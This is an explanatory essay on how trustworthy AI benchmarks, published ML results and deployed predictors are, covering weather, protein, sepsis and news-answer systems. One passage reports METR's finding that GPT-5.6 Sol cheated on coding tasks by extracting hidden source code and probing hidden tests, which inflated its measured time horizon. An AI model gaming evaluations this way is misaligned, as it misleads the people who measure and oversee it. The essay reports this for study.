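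Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, says the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. We would expect higher scores because FrontierMath gives a point only for a final answer that matches the key, and a model's mistake will rarely match a mistake in the key. An error in the key therefore mostly lowers the scores of models that solved the problem. For a model tested on both versions, a rise of this kind means that its old score was too low, since the model hadn't changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) instead says the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities".

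Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to find the suspicious ones from the models' results alone. They assume that a model's total score captures everything its results reveal about its ability. It follows that model i gets question j right with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − zⱼ))),

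where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. For every question this probability rises with ability, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. If a question shows the reverse pattern, something may be wrong with it. Suppose the better models write "$7.00", the weaker ones write "$7", and the grading program accepts only "$7". The better models then fail a question that the weaker ones pass. (The grader for one question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, did reject "$7.00" and accept "$7".)

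The researchers used this method to rank the questions in nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty, but the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark is much lower. According to the paper, about 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid. Even so small a share can affect how models rank. After an earlier group corrected GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, instead gives 5% as the share of benchmarks that could have serious flaws.

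Many of the faults again made models score below their ability. When Truong and colleagues looked at the first 100 questions in GSM8K, they judged about 30 invalid, nearly all because the grading program could reject a right answer in an unexpected format. Their method can't detect a wrong answer key that makes every model fail, because the results for that question don't vary and so can't correlate with anything.

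| Benchmark | Items the auditors reviewed | Judged faulty | Main effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which o3 often failed | 82 | Strict tests lower them, leaks raise them |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | Strict tests lower them, lax tests and lookups raise them |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 | Errors lowered them |
| Nine benchmarks (Stanford) | The 50 most suspicious in each | Up to 42 of 50 | Grading faults often lower them |

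Only the FrontierMath figure comes close to an error rate for a whole benchmark. To estimate the error rate of the others, auditors would need to review items at random. About 200 items would give the rate to within roughly six percentage points. An auditor who wants to repair a benchmark, however, will find more faults in the same time by starting with the suspicious items.

### What a benchmark actually measures

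A benchmark question can test the wrong thing even when its answer key is correct. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability or trait it is meant to. Truong and colleagues found a clear failure of construct validity in AIR-Bench, which tests whether models respond safely to harmful requests. One question, written in heavy slang, asks for a scheming character who is a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, and a technology entrepreneur. The model is supposed to avoid a demeaning stereotype. Models that misinterpreted the slang wrote stories about birds and got better safety scores as a result.

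Another example is a question from a Thai school exam. A doctor hurrying to an emergency hears the national anthem, for which everyone is expected to stand still. In the answer key, the correct response is for the doctor to run to the patient by a route where nobody can see. A model that answers that the doctor should run straight there is marked wrong, although many doctors would say it was right. The question mostly tests whether a model can predict the answer Thai examiners expect.

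Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). Roughly half were meant to measure concepts without an agreed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many of the published rankings may partly reflect chance.

### Three scores for the same model

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, the result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

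The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same test setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
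| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. At the lowest figure, the model is roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but at the highest it would be far ahead of both.

Each rule involves a guess about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend,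 to conclude that the model probably wasn't far beyond its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

### How data leakage makes noise look predictable

Scientists who use learned predictors also rely on test scores, which data leakage can inflate. Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that wouldn't be available in real use, and it is easy to cause by accident.

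Suppose a researcher wants to predict who will respond to a drug. She has 20 patients, ten who responded and ten who didn't, and she has recorded 10,000 genes in each patient as "high" or "low". None of the genes has anything to do with the drug, so each matches a patient's response only as often as a coin toss would. The chance that a particular gene matches at least 17 of the 20 patients is 1,351 in 1,048,576, or about 0.13%. About 13 of the 10,000 genes will therefore do this by luck.

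She picks those 13 genes before splitting the patients into ten for training and ten for testing. Her model predicts each patient's response by a majority vote of the genes. Each gene is right for about 86% of patients. Because different genes are wrong about different patients, the vote is right more than 99% of the time for both training and test patients, but it will be right half the time on new patients.

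Her mistake was to use the test patients' responses when choosing the genes. If she had split the patients first, she would have found about ten genes that matched all ten training patients by luck. These genes would have done no better than chance on the test patients, and she would have seen that they didn't predict response.

| Order of steps | Accuracy on test patients | Accuracy on new patients |
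|---|---|---|
| Choose genes, then split | Over 99% | 50% |
| Split, then choose genes | About 50% | 50% |

She could also have detected the leak by shuffling the responses among the patients and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of genes. The accuracy would still have been over 99%, even though the shuffled responses had no real relation to the genes. Shuffling them only after choosing the genes would not have worked, because the chosen genes would no longer match the responses and the accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, as it would if the original result were real.

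Leakage takes other forms too. A program that predicts high blood pressure could score well because the patients' records include prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. In forecasting, a model may have trained on events that happened after the ones it is supposed to predict.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton collected reports of such errors in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and their online list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are minimum figures because they include only the papers that reviewers in each field happened to find. They don't show what share of papers have leakage, since nobody has checked a random sample across the sciences.

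Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction in detail. Several papers in this field had reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan tried to reproduce four of these papers and found leakage in all four. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

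### Enzymes whose functions were unknown

A clean split between training and test data doesn't help if the real cases differ from both. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gi Bae Kim and colleagues described a transformer that predicts which chemical reaction an enzyme speeds up. It was trained on millions of enzymes and performed well on held-out ones. They then used it to predict what roughly 450 proteins of unknown function do in the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were right.

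Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, recognised one of the three proteins, YciO. The paper gave it the same function as a related protein called TsaC, but her earlier work had indicated that YciO doesn't do that job in the cell. The activity reported in the paper was also about 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. She and her colleagues then checked the other predictions and found that 135 weren't new, because a public database already listed them. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions implausibly often, up to 12 times in one bacterium. The program had also assigned some proteins a role in making mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't make.

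Three laboratory tests were too few to support so many predictions anyway. Even if the researchers had picked the proteins at random and all three results were sound, they could be 95% confident only that more than about 37% of the predictions were right. The test on held-out enzymes doesn't make up for this, because it used enzymes whose functions biologists had already worked out. Enzymes whose functions are still unknown often resemble nothing familiar, or resemble a familiar enzyme but do something else.

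A specialist noticed the problem because they knew this group of proteins. Rerunning the program would have produced the same 450 predictions without revealing it.

### Predicted crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which were the most stable. The researchers called a structure stable if they calculated, using a standard approximation from quantum mechanics, that it has less energy than any combination of known materials it could break down into. On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

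The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. DeepMind told reporters that it stood by all the claims in its paper, and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the materials.

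Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "discovery". DeepMind's claim is about calculated energies, and Cheetham and Seshadri didn't show that those were wrong. They objected that a low calculated energy doesn't make a structure a new material in the chemists' sense. The original paper counted 736 structures that other groups had made independently. These are evidence that the program can identify compounds that exist, but they are 0.2% of the 380,000, and chemists had chosen to make them for their own reasons. They therefore give little idea of how many of the rest anyone could make.

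The criticism of the A-Lab was more serious. In 2024, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined its X-ray measurements, which its software had interpreted automatically, and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. Its targets were mostly ordered crystals, in which, for example, two metals occupy alternating positions. A disordered crystal, in which the same metals are mixed at random over those positions, can produce a similar X-ray pattern. The critics found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but said that the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do on its own.

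### Speed records against slow opponents

Some errors are in how a predictor is compared with other methods, not in the predictor itself. Many papers report that a neural network solves the equations of fluid flow hundreds or thousands of times faster than standard numerical methods. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim checked these claims in a 2024 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. In their view, a fair comparison must use an efficient standard method and match either its accuracy or its running time.

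Suppose a standard solver takes 1,000 seconds to compute a two-dimensional flow with an error of 0.01%, and a network takes one second with an error of 1%. The network is 1,000 times faster only because the solver is doing a much more accurate calculation. For a typical solver, making the grid ten times coarser multiplies the error by 100. It also divides the work by 1,000, because there are a tenth as many points in each direction and a tenth as many time steps. The solver can therefore also reach an error of 1% in one second, so the network is no faster at the same accuracy.

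McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom publish negative results, so the literature can make these networks look better than they are even when each paper contains no errors. In a 2025 commentary in the same journal, Johannes Brandstetter called for better benchmark problems for these solvers. A shared problem with a strong standard solution would at least stop each group from choosing the method it compares its network against.

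Awards don't guarantee that someone has made these checks. *Position* (2025) cites a paper claiming that a way of compressing training data also protects privacy. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), but Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied that it gave no statistically significant evidence of better privacy than a naive baseline, and that an established method was both more accurate and more private. *Position* proposes that conferences set up a track for refutations, since researchers otherwise have little incentive to write them.

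### AI agents that rerun papers

AI agents have made it possible to recheck papers on a much larger scale. In 2026, SAI Labs, a research-evaluation company, used them to test the claims of 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks, according to Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency that credits the story to the journal *Nature*. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded its materials and reran the experiments where they could. Typical claims in this kind of work are that an error is below 5% or that a predicted range covers the test data (Hans and Bilionis, 2026, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*).

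Of the 168 papers, 92 had at least five claims that the agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* says they reproduced "more than two" claims in only 34 of the 92, while Inc. Russia gives the threshold as more than two in five claims. Inc. Russia's version is more likely to be right, because the 80% threshold is also a proportion.

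The claims in the other papers may still be true, since an agent can also fail because the data are private, the experiment needs more computing power than the agent has, or the agent makes a mistake. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, measured how often a failed check reveals something the authors should fix. Their agent examined 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at another conference, after the authors had stated what their code could reproduce and under what conditions. It failed to reproduce 85 of the results, but judged that 68 of those failures gave no reason to ask the authors for a correction or an explanation. Three of the 48 successful checks did require a correction or an explanation.

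If the same proportions held for the ICML papers, four out of five failed reproductions would not be evidence against the authors. There is no reason to expect an exact match, since the papers, the agents and the rules all differed. But the number of failed reproductions clearly can't be used as the number of wrong results.

A larger effort shows how much the outcome depends on who does the checking. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited volunteers to run coding agents on the conference's papers between 15 July and 2 August, and offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants. According to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people took part and produced reports on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one refuted or disputed claim in 23%. It rated 266 papers,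 or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so at least one team in each case was presumably wrong or had tested something different.

Small tests and missing materials limited what the volunteers could do, and $20 doesn't pay for training a large model. Some of the refutations were also mistaken. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

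A reproduction can also succeed when the original finding is wrong. Some scripts rebuild a table from saved numbers without repeating the experiment. Even a complete rerun repeats any leakage in the original. Anyone who ran the gene researcher's code on her 20 patients would also get an accuracy of over 99%, and would have to read the code or try it on new patients to discover the leakage.

Other tools do check papers for errors. James Zou and colleagues at Stanford used one to count mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures in papers from NeurIPS, another large AI conference. According to Qazinform, the average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The count includes trivial slips as well as serious ones, and it depends on how often the tool is wrong. Researchers seem to find such tools useful before publication, when a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check. In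 a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said they had run extra experiments because of its comments.

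## How predictors have performed in use

Benchmarks and papers describe a predictor before most people rely on it. Once they do, they can check its outputs against what happened, if they find out. A weather forecaster finds out within days, but a hospital may never learn whether one of its alerts was right.

### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first learned model, AIFS Single, into daily use in February 2025. The model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours, and so on. ECMWF trained it mainly on ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. In July, ECMWF added AIFS ENS, which produces an ensemble of many possible forecasts instead of one.

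In 2023, Google DeepMind claimed that its learned model GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. ECMWF's experience with its own learned models, called AIFS, supports claims of this kind. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the AIFS models were better than ECMWF's physics-based models for most variables, with errors typically 5–15% smaller several days ahead. For rain, they gained half a day to a day of lead time, so a five-day AIFS forecast was about as good as a physics-based forecast for four to four and a half days ahead. ECMWF reported improvements of up to 25% when it launched AIFS ENS, but that was the best result among many.

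Even in weather forecasting, a system's measured accuracy can depend on what its forecasts are checked against. When ECMWF checked AIFS ENS and the physics ensemble against its own analysis, which combines observations with a short forecast from the physics model, AIFS ENS could look worse for the first part of the forecast. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that this disadvantage disappeared when the checks used readings from weather stations and balloons. High in the atmosphere, at a pressure of 100 hectopascals (hPa), AIFS ENS's temperature forecasts were worse in both checks, though less so against the balloon readings.

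Daily use also exposed problems. Slides from ECMWF (2026) describe very good initial performance from AIFS Single, followed by a fault staff nicknamed "Rain Pox". In October 2025, ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS, like several other learned models, had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. The committee didn't give a cause, but one possibility is distribution shift, because AIFS starts each forecast from the physics model's analysis and ECMWF keeps upgrading that model. For the second version of AIFS ENS, ECMWF published scores with starting conditions from both the old and the new physics model, so users can see whether an upgrade makes the learned model worse.

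### Hurricanes

Learned models have been much better at predicting where a hurricane will go than how strong it will be. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics model in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity.

One reason is that the training data, ERA5, divides the world into squares roughly 28 km wide, which is too coarse to capture the strongest winds near a storm's centre. A model that imitated ERA5 perfectly would still forecast hurricanes that are too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared FGN, a DeepMind ensemble model, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on the tropical cyclones of 2025. FGN forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts to score. But it underestimated peak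 winds, which the physics ensemble forecast more accurately.

DeepMind trained a related model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues settled its design using storms from 2022 and then tested it on later ones (*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics ensemble. Its error in wind speed three days ahead was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model.

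Those are the developer's own results on past storms, but DeepMind has also published live forecasts since June 2025. The US National Hurricane Center found that its official forecasts for 2025 generally beat most models, but DeepMind's were slightly more accurate at short range. In 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any public model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). James Franklin, who supplied those figures, is a co-author of DeepMind's paper, but others can check his figures because DeepMind published the forecasts before anyone knew where the storms would go.

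The physics models are still useful to forecasters. Alet and colleagues simulated adding DeepMind's model to the multi-model averages that the centre already uses. This reduced track errors by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%. At long range, the existing average predicted intensity better than DeepMind's model did alone.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A weather model may forecast well for several years in which no storm is as strong as the worst one possible. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, forecasts such a storm after strong storms are removed from its training data. They identified strong storms by their low central air pressure.

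| Training data (ERA5, 1979–2015) | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, slightly too weak |
| A random 25% removed, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed (25%) | Far too weak |
| Such samples removed in the Atlantic only, or the western Pacific only | Some skill in the ocean with the removed storms |

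The 988 hPa limit roughly corresponds to removing all storms of Category 3 and above. Sun and colleagues trained five models on each dataset from different random starting values, 25 in total. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, their threshold for Category 5. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

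For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms predicted that the pressure would fall below 970 hPa. Models trained without strong storms first predicted that Lee would weaken, and all 255 of their forecasts kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days. The smaller amount of training data does not explain the difference, because removing data at random did not have the same effect.

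The usual scores did not reveal this failure. Models trained with and without strong storms had similar accuracy on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms, and they predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about equally well. A forecaster comparing the models by average accuracy would have had no reason to avoid the one trained without strong storms, and its forecasts came with no sign of a problem.

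The results for single oceans are more encouraging. They suggest that a model can apply what it learned about strong storms in the Pacific to the Atlantic, but only if the storms work in a similar way. The training data still contained deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which get their energy differently, and these didn't help.

The Dubai flood of April 2024 fits this pattern. An average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km across around the city. The highest such average for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi predicted less than 33 mm. Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers think the models learned from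 those. They didn't retrain the models without those storms, so the evidence is less direct than in the FourCastNet experiment.

FourCastNet is older than the models that forecasters now use, and it wasn't designed to produce ensembles. Sun and colleagues didn't test newer models, but they expect them to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way as FourCastNet. WeatherNext Cyclones isn't a counterexample, since its training data included very strong storms. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's physics model still beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other learned models on record-breaking weather. So when a learned model predicts a moderate storm in unprecedented conditions, a forecaster has good reason to check the physics model too.

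### Protein structures

Determining a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years, so people who use a predicted structure usually have nothing to compare it with. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has provided a blind test. Laboratories that have determined a structure but not yet published it share the protein's amino-acid sequence, competitors predict the structure, and independent assessors score the predictions. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.)

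CASP covers about a hundred proteins at a time, and AlphaFold has since predicted structures for more than 200 million. For each amino acid in a prediction, AlphaFold gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This is an estimate of how well that part would match an experimental structure if there were one. The match is calculated as follows:

1. Find every other amino acid within 15 ångströms in the experimental structure.
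2. Compare each of these distances with the same distance in the prediction.
3. Find the percentages that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four.

If 12, 16, 18 and 20 of 20 neighbours agree at the four levels, the match is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100)/4 = 82.5. AlphaFold learned to estimate the match by training on proteins with known structures. Its developers describe estimates above 90 as very high confidence and below 50 as very low.

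A 2021 study compared confidence scores for predicted protein structures with the accuracy of the predictions on 10,795 protein chains whose structures had recently been published. On average, confidence and accuracy agreed closely, and a chain with a confidence of 90 had an expected accuracy of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so the prediction for a single chain could be noticeably better or worse than its score suggested. The study covered only proteins whose structures researchers had been able to determine.

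Because published structures are partly interpretations of measurements, a 2023 paper in *Nature Methods* by Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data from 102 crystals. The average correlation with the data was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. Even in the parts predicted with very high confidence, errors were about twice as large as those in experimental structures, and roughly 10% of these parts had substantial errors. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses, which is sensible for a drug designer, who may need to know the position of a few atoms to within an ångström.

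AlphaFold's confidence score ignores distances above 15 ångströms, so two halves of a protein can both score highly even if AlphaFold has put them together at the wrong angle. A separate score, predicted aligned error, is meant to reveal such errors.

Some proteins have more than one correct structure. In 2022, Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found that 94% of AlphaFold's predictions for proteins that switch between two folds matched one fold but not the other. AlphaFold's confidence scores were still moderate to high for about three-quarters of the parts that change. The scores don't measure whether a protein stays in one shape, though a biologist could mistake a high score for evidence that it does.

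### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

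Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, which Epic said hospitals must do before using it. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. This version also addressed the criticism that the first used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could reflect a doctor's own suspicion of infection.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version while four US health systems were using it. Their study covered 227,091 hospital visits. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

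| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its claim largely held up. The old version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The hospital mattered about as much as the version, since the old model did better at its best site than the new one did at its worst. A hospital in Michigan that copied MetroHealth's threshold would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUCs exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet. Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores for such patients.

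These results count each hospital visit once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 using every score. The second figure is closer to a doctor's situation, because she doesn't know whether a patient's current score will be the highest.

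The alerts can also change the results used to judge them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. Suppose 30 of 100 alerted patients would develop sepsis without treatment. Early treatment prevents it in 10 of them, so Wong and colleagues would count those alerts as false. In another 10 alerted patients, the organs are failing for a different reason, but the alert prompts the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, so they would count these patients as having sepsis. The measured success rate would still be 30%, although 10 of the 30 patients counted did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large overall effect unlikely, but opposite effects like these could cancel out.

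A randomised trial can measure whether patients do better when doctors use a predictor, and the result includes any effect the predictor has on the doctors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Over about two years, researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. The results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported method was not appreciably worse, and it reduced the number of readings by 44%. Wong and colleagues' study of sepsis alerts measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the alerts saved lives.

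### Answers about the news

People who ask a chatbot about the news may never find out that an answer was wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, journalists checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, which reproduces the EBU's announcement, reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. That figure includes problems with sources, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, according to another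 copy of the announcement at Library Learning Space. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sources. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the 45% doesn't describe the assistants in use in late 2026. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers from December 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study added many broadcasters and languages, but the EBU also reported some improvement since the BBC's study. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

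The standard for judging answers is also less settled than in weather forecasting, since two journalists could reasonably disagree about whether missing context is a significant problem. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because the assistants compete with them for audiences and use their reporting. Their judgements may still be right, but it would help if people without this interest graded a sample of the same answers.

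### Why the evidence is stronger in some fields

| | When the truth arrives | What establishes it | Can acting on the output change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Within days | Instruments | No |
| Protein structure | After months or years, if at all | Laboratory measurements | No |
| Sepsis | Usually within hours or days | Test results and doctors' decisions | Yes |
| News answers | Often never | Journalists' judgement | Rarely |

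Fast feedback doesn't guarantee that a predictor will be tested promptly. Sepsis develops quickly, but the second version of Epic's sepsis model had been available for more than three years before Wong and colleagues published their test of it at several health systems. They found no earlier independent test of this kind. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. The outcomes were in the hospitals' records, but people still had to agree on a definition of sepsis, apply it at every site and publish the results. Weather services routinely do the equivalent work for their forecasts.

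The number of confirmed outcomes also limits how soon anyone can notice a change in the error rate. Suppose a hospital knows that its tumour detector has been wrong on 2% of scans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, it needs about 1,750 new scans with confirmed diagnoses. At ten a day, that takes nearly six months.

Even then, the confirmed cases may not be representative. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour, and the detector flags 200 scans, including 90 of those with tumours. If the hospital does biopsies only on flagged patients, it learns that 45% of the alarms are right, but it doesn't learn about the ten tumours the detector missed. Only about one in 1,000 unflagged scans contains a missed tumour, so the hospital would have to check a random sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Following all the patients and recording later cancers, as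 the Swedish trial did, would reveal more of the missed tumours but would take years.

Hospitals can get cleaner evidence about a new predictor by first running it silently, without showing doctors its scores. The scores then can't affect treatment or the outcomes used to judge them. But a silent test can't show how doctors will respond once they see the alerts.

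## Whether users can tell when an output deserves trust

Researchers study how people respond to an AI's answers by giving them cases whose right answers are known. In a common design, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then keep or change their own. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

### Why trust and acceptance rates are not enough

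Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 scans, and two doctors each accept 80 of its answers.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 scans) | Doctor A: 76, Doctor B: 64 | Doctor A: 4, Doctor B: 16 |
| AI wrong (20 scans) | Doctor A: 4, Doctor B: 16 | Doctor A: 16, Doctor B: 4 |

Both doctors accept 80% of the AI's answers, and both might rate their trust in it as eight out of ten. But Doctor B accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, so she isn't telling them apart. She makes 32 mistakes, compared with Doctor A's eight.

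*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the rate at which users accept an AI's answers includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers therefore count only cases where the user and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging a person's reliance on an AI by how each case turns out. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, but an outcome-based definition counts this as a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. The paper proposes judging instead whether she follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is fairer to her, but researchers still need the outcomes to know how many wrong answers people accept.

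Surveys of stated trust can't show whether users can tell when an output deserves trust, because they don't compare users' choices with the right answers. According to the essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, Anthropic surveyed 81,000 people and found that unreliability was their most common worry about AI, but people who worry about errors may still accept them.

### Confidence and wording

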